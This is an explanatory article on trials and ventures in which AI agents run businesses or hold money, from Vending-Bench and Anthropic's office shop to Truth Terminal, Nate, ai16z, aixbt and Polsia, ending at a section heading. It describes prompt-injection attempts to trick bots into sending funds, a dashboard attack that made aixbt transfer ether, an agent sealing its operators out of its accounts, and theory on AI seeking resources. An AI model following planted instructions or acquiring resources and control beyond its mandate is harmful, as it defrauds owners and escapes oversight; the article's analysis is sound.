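# AI agents that run businesses and earn money: trials in real and simulated markets, 2024 to 2026

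## Agents, profit and autonomy: what is being tested

Since 2024, AI companies, researchers and hobbyists have put AI agents in charge of vending machines, shops, a café, trading accounts and simulated companies, usually with an instruction to make money. These agents are language models, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with access to business tools such as email, web search, a price list and a balance to spend. Some agents finished with more money than they started with, some went bankrupt, and one AI persona became rich in cryptocurrency. Conclusions about the AI from these outcomes depend on how the money is counted and how much of the work people did.

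### How an agent works

Researchers do not agree on what the word "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasises independence from the user, describing systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises control over the steps, describing systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree and group ways of testing agents into five categories: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time.

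A narrower definition is enough for business trials. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results, to pursue a goal over many steps. Backlund and Petersson (2025) built their agent this way in *Vending-Bench*, their simulation of a vending machine business. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems.

A language model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, known as the scaffold, supplies the standing instructions, the tools, the memory and the schedule on which the model runs. The model does nothing between runs. Suppose a vending machine has nine cans of cola left. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the recent history and the morning's sales report. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, such as to email a wholesaler and order 60 cans. The scaffold recognises the request,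 sends the email and records this in the history. It then calls the model again with the longer history, and the model may check the balance, raise a price or request the start of the next day.

Since every action passes through the scaffold, a score measures the model and the scaffold together. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode, Andon Labs' founders said they keep their scaffold simple and give every model the same one because they want to test the model. They conceded that the scaffold they chose may happen to suit some models better than others. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which describes how its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office in 2025, attributes many of the agent's mistakes to missing scaffolding.

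A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In most of their experiments, Backlund and Petersson gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, very roughly 22,000 English words. The history of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reached that limit after 51 simulated days on average, and after that each new message pushed out the oldest text.

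This hardly matters for a chatbot that answers one question, but an agent running a shop may need in June the account number that a supplier asked for in March. Designers therefore add memory outside the context window. The Vending-Bench agent had a scratchpad for free notes, a store of labelled entries and a database that it could search by meaning. Notes help only if the agent goes back to them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every simulated day but never retrieved one. Long-term coherence is the ability to keep to a goal, and to an accurate picture of the situation, over thousands of steps. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that capable models had not become digital co-workers because they lacked it, and Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench to measure it.

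### What counts as profit

Suppose an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for 30 days. It buys 400 cans at $1 each and sells 300 of them at $2, so its revenue, the total customers pay, is $600. Subtracting the $300 it paid for the cans it sold leaves a gross profit of $300. Its gross margin, or gross profit as a share of revenue, is 50%. Operating profit is revenue minus all running costs, which include goods, rent, wages and inference (running the model). If the site charges $2 a day, a person spends eight hours restocking at $20 an hour, and the model costs $100 for the month, the agent makes an operating loss of $20.

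| Costs counted | Result for the month |
|---|---|
| Goods ($300) | $300 |
| Goods and rent ($60) | $240 |
| Goods, rent and wages ($160) | $80 |
| Goods, rent, wages and inference ($100) | −$20 |

The cans, the customers and the agent's decisions are the same in every row, but only the last row is the operating profit. If the experimenter pays for the model and has its staff fill the machine for free, the shop's books will show a gain of $240 without any false entries.

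Net worth, by contrast, measures wealth at one moment. It is cash plus the value of unsold stock and uncollected takings. If the business doesn't pay for wages or inference, the agent might end the month with $590 in the bank, $50 in coins inside the machine and 100 unsold cans that cost $100. Its net worth would be $740, but its score would be $590 on a test that counts only the final bank balance. If the business has to pay for both wages and inference, its net worth falls to $480, less than it began with.

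In Vending-Bench, agents also began with $500, and Backlund and Petersson ranked them by net worth. This measure valued unsold cans at what they cost, which assumes that somebody will buy them. Seven of the ten runs by the two best models increased their net worth, but only one of the ten ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent had kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storeroom. Net worth also left out the cost of inference, although most runs used around 25 million tokens. For the successor test, *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs switched to the bank balance after a simulated year and told the agent that unrealised profits would not count. The company charts the cost of running each model separately from the score.

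Sales figures from real machines need the same care. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports "$14,000+ total sales (not profits)" from seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. That is about $2,000 a machine, and 100 hours of human help at $20 an hour would use it up, before counting the cost of the goods.

If the aim is to compare how well two models buy and set prices, leaving out the same wage bill for both does little harm. But testing whether an AI business could continue without a sponsor requires counting every cost, especially inference, because an agent that earns less than it costs to run can continue only while someone else covers the loss.

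### Autonomous in what respect?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels, in which the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action can have less autonomy than an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes whether a human must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. A shop owner, for example, can cancel next week's discount but can't recover goods that have already been sold at a loss.

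A business fits badly on one scale, because the same person may merely observe the pricing and yet carry every crate. It is more useful to ask seven things separately:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who supplies the capital?
3. Who decides what to buy, what to charge and whom to deal with?
4. Who approves payments?
5. Who does the physical work?
6. Who bears the losses?
7. Who legally owns the proceeds?

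An agent can be autonomous in one of these respects and wholly dependent in another. Andon Labs says the agents running its office machines made all the business decisions. The company helped with ordering and restocking on request, for a fee. An approver can also be an agent. In a later phase of its office shop, Anthropic installed a second agent as chief executive, which announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

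The wording of a trial misleads most easily about losses and ownership. Anthropic's instructions told the shop agent that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff. These statements don't transfer any property. In a real shop, the money belongs to the people or firms behind the account, and they bear the loss if it runs out. Attribution, which means working out how much of an outcome is due to the agent and how much to the people and circumstances around it, has to begin from the answers to all seven questions.

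### Why researchers watch for AI that earns money

People worried about machines gathering wealth before any machine could try to. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to acquire resources, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained this by arguing that having more resources helps with almost all goals. The usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended this example to money. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. A goal unrelated to wealth therefore produces a subgoal of getting money, and if nothing in the robot's goals counts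 against theft, robbing a bank is one way to get it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to them. Some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Intelligent agents are likely to notice this, so many of them will probably pursue those means, whatever their final goals. Bostrom counts acquiring resources among these means, but adds that it may often not be worth the effort for agents that can't do it easily or that compete with others of similar power. This seems to apply to an agent selling cola on thin margins.

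Researchers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory and found that a rational agent, even with randomly chosen desires, leans towards options that leave less to chance and towards preserving the desires it has. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without already knowing its final goals. Tarsney adds that the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. None of these findings undermines the more modest claim that money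 is useful for a great many purposes, but it remains uncertain whether an AI system would pursue money unasked, and how far it would go.

A trial in which the agent is told to make a profit cannot settle that doubt, because the wish for money came from the person who wrote the instructions. It can show whether the agent is able to make money, which is worth measuring whichever side is right about motives. As Anthropic notes, people who want to finance harmful activities could use such an agent too. Backlund and Petersson call acquiring capital a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios, and their company began with unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic among its early customers. They also had a more practical reason to measure results in dollars. Earnings have no upper limit, while scores on a percentage test stop at 100 and often stop being informative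 sooner, because flawed questions make 92 and 93 indistinguishable.

Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, made the best-known proposal for a test of this kind. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people could not tell its conversation from a human's. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) thought that language models had nearly passed this test, or arguably had already, and that it revealed little about what they could do. He proposed instead to give an AI a $100,000 investment and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns.

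Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objected that most people would fail the test, and that a spreadsheet script tracking mutual funds could pass if given enough time. The deadline rules out such a script, because $100,000 growing at 7% a year takes about 34 years to reach $1 million. But the shorter version that Suleyman gave in January 2026, quoted in Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026), omits both the deadline and the retail platform, and adds only that the agent must make the money legally.

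A harder problem is that an agent with no business skill could pass by luck. If it staked the whole $100,000 on a single fair bet, it could have a one in ten chance of ending with $1 million and a nine in ten chance of losing everything, and Suleyman's essay does not specify how many attempts are allowed. It also does not specify whether the $1 million is revenue or profit, and a shop can take $1 million from its customers while losing money on every sale. The essay is more exact about autonomy. A human would still approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts, while the AI would do the work in between. Suleyman wrote in July 2023 that something like this could be as little as two years away.

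## 2024: Truth Terminal and its cryptocurrency windfall

Fifteen months after Suleyman's essay, a cryptocurrency wallet kept for an AI bot called Truth Terminal, or Terminal of Truths, held tokens worth more than $1 million. The bot wrote crude jokes and musings for the social network X, and had not designed a product or dealt with a manufacturer. Strangers had sent it the tokens as gifts.

### From two chatbots to an account on X

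Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built the bot from an earlier experiment. In March 2024 Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms, a website where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. According to *Truth Terminal*, an online reconstruction of the events, the opening script included an instruction to let their imagination run free and an assurance that they were in a safe environment. The models produced more than 9,000 conversations. One recurring theme was a joke religion based on "goatse", a notorious obscene image from the early web, and in April Ayrey published a mock-academic paper about it with Claude as co-author.

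Ayrey then fine-tuned a different model on the results, continuing its training on a small set of chosen texts so that its output would resemble them. The model was a version of Meta's Llama 70B, which anyone can download and modify. The texts included about 500 of the strangest conversations and the paper on the goatse religion. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a profile of the bot, also lists Ayrey's brainstorming sessions and journal entries. On 17 June 2024 Ayrey connected the model to X through a simple text terminal, where it could post messages by writing commands.

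The bot first mentioned goatse on 8 July, after three weeks of posts on other subjects, and from then on it promoted a coming "Goatse Singularity". The reconstruction compares the bot to a sleeper agent, a model with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. But Ayrey had trained the model on a paper about goatse, so the posts are not surprising, and the bot's apparent mission came largely from the texts he had picked.

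### The $50,000 grant

The journalist Helm reported in The Information that Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it that summer. The bot soon posted requests for money. In *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, Squiffs quotes a request for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". The bot also posted that it could use a processor of its own and a "token of appreciation" for its creator. On 9 July Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted. DL News reported that Ayrey had created the wallet.

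Andreessen later described the payment as an unconditional research grant to the bot and to Ayrey. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was funding a person, and that both men played up the story of an independent machine. Either way, the money was a gift, and it brought publicity. By late October the account had 113,000 followers.

### A stranger creates GOAT

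A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token with no business behind it, whose price depends on attention and jokes. Anyone can create one anonymously within minutes on websites such as Pump.fun. The bot had listed launching a cryptocurrency among its plans when Andreessen asked what it would do with money. Ayrey hinted at something similar in August, but it was an outsider who eventually launched one.

On the evening of 10 October 2024 the bot posted about an imaginary species called *Goatseus Maximus*. About an hour later an X user replied with a link to a new token of that name, GOAT for short. Buyers of the token began coaxing the bot to discuss it. Two hours after the link appeared, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed GOAT, and 12 minutes later the bot posted that it did.

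GOAT launched on a Thursday with a total market value of about $4,000. That value passed $150 million by the following Monday and $225 million the next day. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), an academic study of the culture around such bots, puts it at over $500 million after little more than a week. The value later passed $1 billion.

Truth Terminal owned only a small share of the GOAT tokens. An X user invited it to post a wallet address so that people could send it some, and it replied with one. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) counts about 1.93 million tokens in the wallet and dates its first million dollars to 20 October, when the price reached 52 cents. The wallet held roughly 0.2% of the billion or so GOAT tokens, a share worth about $290,000 when GOAT as a whole was worth $150 million.

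### Who wrote the posts and who chose them

Ayrey said that the bot wrote all its posts itself, in a statement relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. But Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* notes that Ayrey approved the posts, and Lazar adds that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which messages the bot would answer. Some coverage nonetheless described the bot as fully independent. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*, for example, said it could post without human intervention.

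These statements are compatible because a language model can continue the same text in many ways. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey described choosing among these "branches" and continuing from the ones that seemed novel. Suppose the model drafts ten replies to a question about a token, and four of them praise it. If the operator posts one of those four, readers on X see only that draft. The model wrote every word of it, but the operator decided that the bot would endorse the token.

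Other people also influenced the drafts, because the model's output depended on the messages it received. After traders flooded the account with messages about tokens, Ayrey complained that all of the bot's likely continuations were promoting coins and that the way it handled mentions needed rethinking.

The bot had even less control over the money. Ayrey managed the wallet, and the bot could not sign transactions, the step that authorises a transfer. Many people tried to trick it into sending them funds by planting instructions in their messages. Lazar calls this pointless, because the bot could act only through Ayrey, whom he describes as "the agent's agent". By late October, Ayrey also held 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth over $800,000. He said others had given him the tokens, and he had not traded them since the excitement began.

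### Why market value is not income

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. A small purchase can set the price used for every token, including those that did not change hands, so buyers need not have paid that total.

Many memecoins trade against an automated pool that holds both tokens and money. A common rule sets the price so that the number of tokens in the pool, multiplied by the number of dollars, stays constant. If a billion tokens exist and the pool holds 10 million of them and $1 million, the price is 10 cents. The token's market value is then $100 million, and a holding of 10 million tokens is worth $1 million on paper.

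If this person sells everything to the pool, the pool then holds 20 million tokens. Its money must halve to $500,000 to keep the product constant, so the seller receives $500,000, half of what the holding seemed to be worth. The price drops to 2.5 cents and the token's market value falls by $75 million, although only $500,000 has left the pool. By the same arithmetic, if someone had instead spent $1 million buying tokens from the original pool, the price would have risen to 40 cents and the market value to $400 million.

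The example leaves out fees and other traders, who might buy as the price falls or rush to sell first. It also shows that smaller sales lose less of their paper value. A person selling only 100,000 tokens into the original pool would receive about $9,900 for a holding worth $10,000 on paper. The bot's GOAT was a small holding in a busy market, and Lazar thought the bot could probably sell a good part of it without moving the price. Most of the other gifts were harder to sell. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, reported in early 2025 that the wallet held more than 500 donated memecoins worth $43 million on paper, and that selling them would essentially kill the projects behind them.

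Even a holding that its owner can sell immediately may quickly lose much of its value. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes another gift to the wallet, whose value fell from over $7 million to $4.4 million within a day. The value of the original 1.93 million GOAT also swung widely. The first three prices below are Lazar's, and the last comes from CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025).

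| Date | Price of one GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $1.00 million |
| Peak before 25 October 2024 | $0.85 | $1.64 million |
| 25 October 2024 | $0.70 | $1.35 million |
| 23 January 2025 | $0.32 | $0.61 million |

A test that counts only final cash, as Vending-Bench 2 does, would have valued this holding at zero on all four dates. A net worth calculation would have used the full values in the right-hand column. Selling the holding would have raised an amount between the two, depending on when and how the people with the keys chose to sell.

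### The wallet and its guardians since 2025

In January 2025 they sold Fartcoin, a second memecoin with roots in Ayrey's experiments. Unknown traders had created the token, whose name came from a list of fundraising ideas in an Infinite Backrooms conversation. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. They accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would affect prices, and completed the deal on 21 January. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, put the sale at $25 million. Fartcoin still fell by 13% in a day when the news came out.

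If Amaral's figure is right, the gifts turned into hundreds of times as much money as Andreessen's grant, so at least part of the fortune was real. But people, rather than Truth Terminal, found the buyer, negotiated the terms and chose to put part of the proceeds into more GOAT.

Ayrey announced at the same time that a new foundation would hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property, and that a council of people would act for the bot. He compared the arrangement to a guardianship and called it a short-term solution until the bot could become an autonomous entity. He said the foundation had enough capital to hire staff, award grants and buy the processors that AI models run on. Omohundro expected AI systems to seek these kinds of resources, though in this case a human council would do the buying.

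The bot has gained little independence since. A Solana Compass profile from October 2025 or later identifies the legal body as a non-profit called the Truth Collective. The project's official wiki still listed the bot's "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood as a long-term goal. Ayrey had connected the bot to a new program called World Interface but still approved its posts, and a small council controlled the wallet. GOAT's market value had fallen sharply from its peak of over $1 billion, and the wallet, still mostly memecoins, had also lost much of its value.

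### Persuasion or speculation

Some writers hold that the AI earned its fortune by persuading people. The reconstruction of the events concludes that AI can manipulate markets, citing a 30% rise in another token, Russell, within hours of a brief endorsement by the bot. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), a paper on the dangers of such agents, credits the bot's promotion with raising the value of its GOAT holdings above $1 million. Ayrey told CIP that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". This view has some merit, because without the bot's posts there would have been no GOAT and nothing for Andreessen to pay for.

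On the other reading, people were speculating on a story about an AI. According to Protos, traders fooled themselves into believing that an AI had created a valuable token, and Ayrey was a skilled storyteller. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* treats the episode as an example of "hyperstition", a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. Buyers only needed to expect that other people would find an AI with its own religion and coin irresistible and would pay more for the token later, whether or not they found the bot's arguments convincing themselves.

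Two incidents support the second reading. In October GOAT's price plunged when someone took a spelling error in one of the bot's posts as proof that a human was writing them. The posts were as funny or as persuasive as before, so buyers must have valued the coin partly because they believed an AI had written them. On 29 October attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a fake token named after Infinite Backrooms. The bot posted nothing about the token, but the attackers made about $600,000 before its price collapsed.

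Neither incident was a controlled experiment, and memecoin prices fluctuate for many reasons. The story that attracted traders was also based on real model output, much of it stranger than a person would be likely to invent. But the claim that the model persuaded people holds only if the model produced the effect, rather than Ayrey's selection among its drafts. A test would have to let the model post without a human choosing its words, then compare the gifts it attracted with those sent to a person posting the same jokes.

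## 2024 to 2026: companies, funds and tokens sold as run by AI

Ayrey spoke openly about choosing among Truth Terminal's drafts. Other founders have raised money by advertising an AI that shops, invests or runs a company with little or no human help. Outsiders find such claims hard to check because they see only the result, such as a delivered pair of shoes or a post about a token, and a person could have placed the order or written the post. Court cases have since made some internal records public, though most of what the plaintiffs and prosecutors say about them remains unproven.

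### Nate's automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to speed up online shopping. A user buying trainers on any shop's website would tap "buy" once, and the app would choose the size, enter the address and card details and confirm the order. Nate predates today's language-model agents, but Saniger pitched it to investors in similar terms, as an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention".

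In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger for fraud, and federal prosecutors indicted him. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), a prospective investor asked him in February 2020 how often a human had to step in. He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The investor put in $4 million about five weeks later. The SEC alleges that people were then completing virtually every order by hand. It also cites a June 2021 message in which an employee told Saniger that the automation rate, the share of orders completed without manual work, was "essentially zero".

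In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases. Prosecutors accept that Saniger acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but say the technology never completed purchases consistently. In late 2021 Nate added simple bots, which worked only on particular websites.

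The investor had tried the app before investing, and the purchase went through, but the test could not show whether software or a person had placed the order. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete quickly. Internal records of ordinary customers' orders would have been better evidence, but prosecutors say he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret.

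Nate raised over $42 million, and Saniger sold about $3 million of his own shares. A news article in June 2022 cast doubt on the company's AI. Nate failed to raise a further round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, when the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed them in *The First Real Test* (2026). The firm describes Saniger's as the first case about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. In March 2024, for example, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions settled with the SEC, paying penalties of $225,000 and $175,000, after it found that they had advertised AI abilities they lacked. Neither admitted or denied the findings. Courts have therefore had little chance to decide when exaggerating a company's automation becomes fraud.

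### The ai16z fund

On 24 October 2024, two weeks after GOAT appeared, Shaw Walters's project ai16z launched a token for what it presented as a venture fund run by AI. The name imitated a16z, the abbreviation for Marc Andreessen's investment firm, and the fund's agent was called "Marc AIndreessen". According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the project described this agent as the core decision-maker for investments. The project renamed itself ElizaOS in January 2025, after Andreessen's firm objected to the original branding.

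The fund was also a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members use tokens to govern a shared pool of money. *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026) reports that the project invited token holders to propose investments and vote on them. People therefore had a role in the decisions even in the advertised design.

A class action filed in April 2026 alleged that the AI's role was fake and that Walters and other insiders controlled the supposedly independent agent. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive's summary, the plaintiffs said that people operated it manually. They also alleged that insiders had diluted existing holders when the project exchanged its old tokens for new ones. ClaimDepot's *AI16Z class action alleges founders faked AI agent* reports that the complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses.

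Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. In August 2026 he announced that the project had settled by handing over its remaining treasury, and declared the token dead. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* puts the token's market value at about $305,000, down from $2.5 billion. Buyers had paid in far less than $2.5 billion, for the same reasons as with GOAT, so the fall greatly overstates their losses.

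Because of the settlement, no court has ruled on who chose the investments. Walters's team built ElizaOS, a working open-source framework for building and running agents, and he plans to continue with it. The framework is not evidence that an agent managed the fund.

In another proposed class action, a Canadian investor accuses the founders of the Zerebro token of promoting fake AI, manipulating token markets and staging the death of one founder, according to the ABA Journal.

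### The theft from aixbt

A theft provided evidence that humans had access to aixbt, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records a report that an attacker entered the bot's control dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts. The bot then transferred 55.5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) calls the bot "supposedly autonomous" and reports the maintainer's account of the breach. The team paused the dashboard and moved the wallet's keys.

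If this account is right, aixbt, unlike Truth Terminal, could send money without a person approving the payment. Anyone who could log in to its operators' dashboard could give it orders, so the attacker did not have to persuade the model in public.

### Polsia's companies

Ben Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, launched Polsia in December 2025. Customers pay about $50 a month plus 20% of any revenue for a company that AI agents build and run. Each night, according to Lex's *Robot Money and the Financial System for AI*, an agent reviews the state of the company, decides what to build and does the work, then emails the customer in the morning. The agents can also set up the company's servers, payment account and email. In March 2026, when Lex was writing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the strategic decisions.

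Broca also advertised Polsia by describing how he used it himself. He wrote on Product Hunt that the system had suggested raising money, so he gave it his inbox for 14 days. He said it was replying to investors and negotiating terms "all without me". By May 2026 the company was advertising annual recurring revenue (ARR) of nearly $10 million. Palazzolo explains in *AI Startups' Revenue Disclosures Get Worse* that start-ups typically calculate ARR by multiplying the past month's subscription revenue by 12, which makes revenue look bigger than it is. If 1,000 people subscribe at $50 a month in May, ARR is $600,000, even if half of them cancel in June.

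An anonymous critic published a hostile audit of Polsia's public data, *$30M for AISLOP* (2026), named after the company's reported $30 million funding round and its name spelled backwards. The audit gives the queries behind its main figures so that readers can repeat them. It breaks down the headline figure for 22 May 2026 like this:

| Source of money, last 30 days × 12 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
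| Subscriptions | $4.64 million | 47.8% |
| One-off packs | $1.97 million | 20.3% |
| Money passed on to buy advertising | $1.93 million | 19.9% |
| One-hour "boosts" | $0.80 million | 8.2% |
| Payments through customers' companies | $0.36 million | 3.7% |

Broca conceded part of this in an interview with Warner, *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*. He said that about half of new customers leave in the first month, many of whom had signed up only to look around, and that some of the revenue does not recur.

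The last row of the table, about $30,000 a month, is the table's best evidence on whether the agents can run businesses. The audit counted 7,437 active companies among the 118,683 ever created. The average active company therefore took in about $4 a month if the row records everything that buyers paid, or about $20 if it records only Polsia's 20% share. Either way, the typical company did not earn back its subscription. All 16 companies that Polsia showcased reported zero revenue. When asked why few of the companies made much money, Broca replied that most online shops are unprofitable too and that Polsia had launched only a few months earlier.

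Some of the critic's other conclusions go too far. The critic claims that Polsia's true recurring revenue is close to zero, because a monthly loss of 48% would leave only 0.04% of subscribers after a year. This assumes that long-standing customers cancel at the same rate as new ones, and it ignores new sign-ups. In the audit, the critic also found software for human reviewers to grade the agents' work, and controls that let Polsia's administrators override or halt any company. Both findings contradict the image of a business without people, but grading work is different from doing it, and administrators may seldom use the controls.

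Broca's own estimate is more modest than his advertising. According to TBPN Digest's *Polsia* (2026), an interview summary, he said AI does about 80% of the operational work, while people contribute taste, positioning and an audience. These human contributions may well determine whether anyone buys.

A future success among Polsia's companies would also be weak evidence of skill. Todasco, who tried the service, compares it in *The Startup Slop Problem* to an old stock-tipping scam. A broker writes to thousands of people, sending some of them one prediction and the rest the opposite, then writes again only to those who received the correct one. After several rounds, a few recipients have seen a perfect record. Among more than 100,000 automated companies, one or two could do well by chance.

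### Why people misstate autonomy

Nate's automation rate mattered to investors because it determined whether they were buying into a software company or a call centre. A customer buying trainers may not care whether a person or a program places the order, but the difference affects the company's costs. If a worker earning $6 an hour needs five minutes for each order, a million orders cost $500,000 in wages, and the next million cost the same again. Software that could do the job might handle the second million for very little.

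Tokens depend even more on the claim, because many, like GOAT, have no other product. Autonomy also makes a good story, which brings free publicity and sometimes capital. In *Polsia*, Conrad said his venture firm invested because Broca had made the one-person company real. Lex expected most revenue on such platforms to come from curiosity, and was launching a token for AI agents in the same newsletter.

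A company that advertises its AI as autonomous can have reason to play down that autonomy when something goes wrong. Kortix sells a service for creating "autonomous AI agents", but its *Legal Information* makes users solely responsible for the legality of the tasks their agents perform and disclaims the company's liability for the agents' actions. An operator facing a regulator might stress how closely staff supervised an agent that its marketing called independent. Another might blame the agent to escape responsibility. A company's description of its AI is therefore weak evidence unless someone can check it against records of what the staff and the AI each did.

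### Sealing the keys

Engineers from Nous Research, an AI company, and the cryptocurrency group Flashbots tried to replace such trust with a technical proof. They cited Truth Terminal, whose operator could always post in its name, as an example of the problem. They designed their own agent, TEE_HEE, so that no person would hold the password to its X account or the key to its Ethereum wallet.

The agent ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change while it is running. Securing the wallet was easy because the program generated the key inside this area and never released it. For the X account, the developers first gave the program the login details of an email account with no recovery options. The program changed the email password to one that only it had. It then logged in to X, changed that password too,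 linked the account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. From then on it posted every 30 minutes.

Outsiders can check this through remote attestation. The hardware signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. Anyone can build the published source code and compare fingerprints. The certificate also includes the X account's name, and the program produces the certificate only after changing the account's password. A valid certificate shows that this program took control of that account, as long as Intel, which makes the chip, can be trusted.

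The developers acknowledged that the proof had limits. The language model ran outside the protected area, and TEE_HEE reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models. A dishonest OpenRouter employee could in principle have written the replies. The developers could also unplug the machine, and after seven days the program revealed the passwords to them to let them recover the account.

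Sealing aixbt's wallet and removing its dashboard would have blocked the reported theft, but it would also have prevented the operators from moving the keys when something else went wrong.

In its post, Nous Research calls any agent without such a certificate a "sophisticated puppet". But a program that published sentences from a list written by its developer could get an equally valid certificate. Attestation shows which program controls an account, and so whether a person can post from it or approve its payments. People still chose TEE_HEE's model, wrote its instructions, paid for its computing and publicised it. Controlling a key also does not make a program the legal owner of the money, although Nous Research describes the agent as having "exclusive ownership" of its accounts.

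Sealing would have prevented Ayrey from choosing among Truth Terminal's drafts, but an operator could still seal 100 agents, wait a month and publicise only the one that had attracted the most gifts. That agent's certificate would be genuine, but nobody could judge its skill without knowing about the other 99.

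## February 2025: the first simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench*, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, simulates the whole business, so nobody can step in and do the agent's work. With Nate, outsiders could not check who had filled the orders. The operator of a sealed agent could still hide 99 failures, but the paper avoids this by reporting five runs of each model and giving the worst result beside the average.

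The scores are out of date. They come from models from 2024 and early 2025, and Andon Labs has since replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2, which adds adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries. The original is still worth studying to see how its agents failed and how little can be concluded from five runs.

### The set-up

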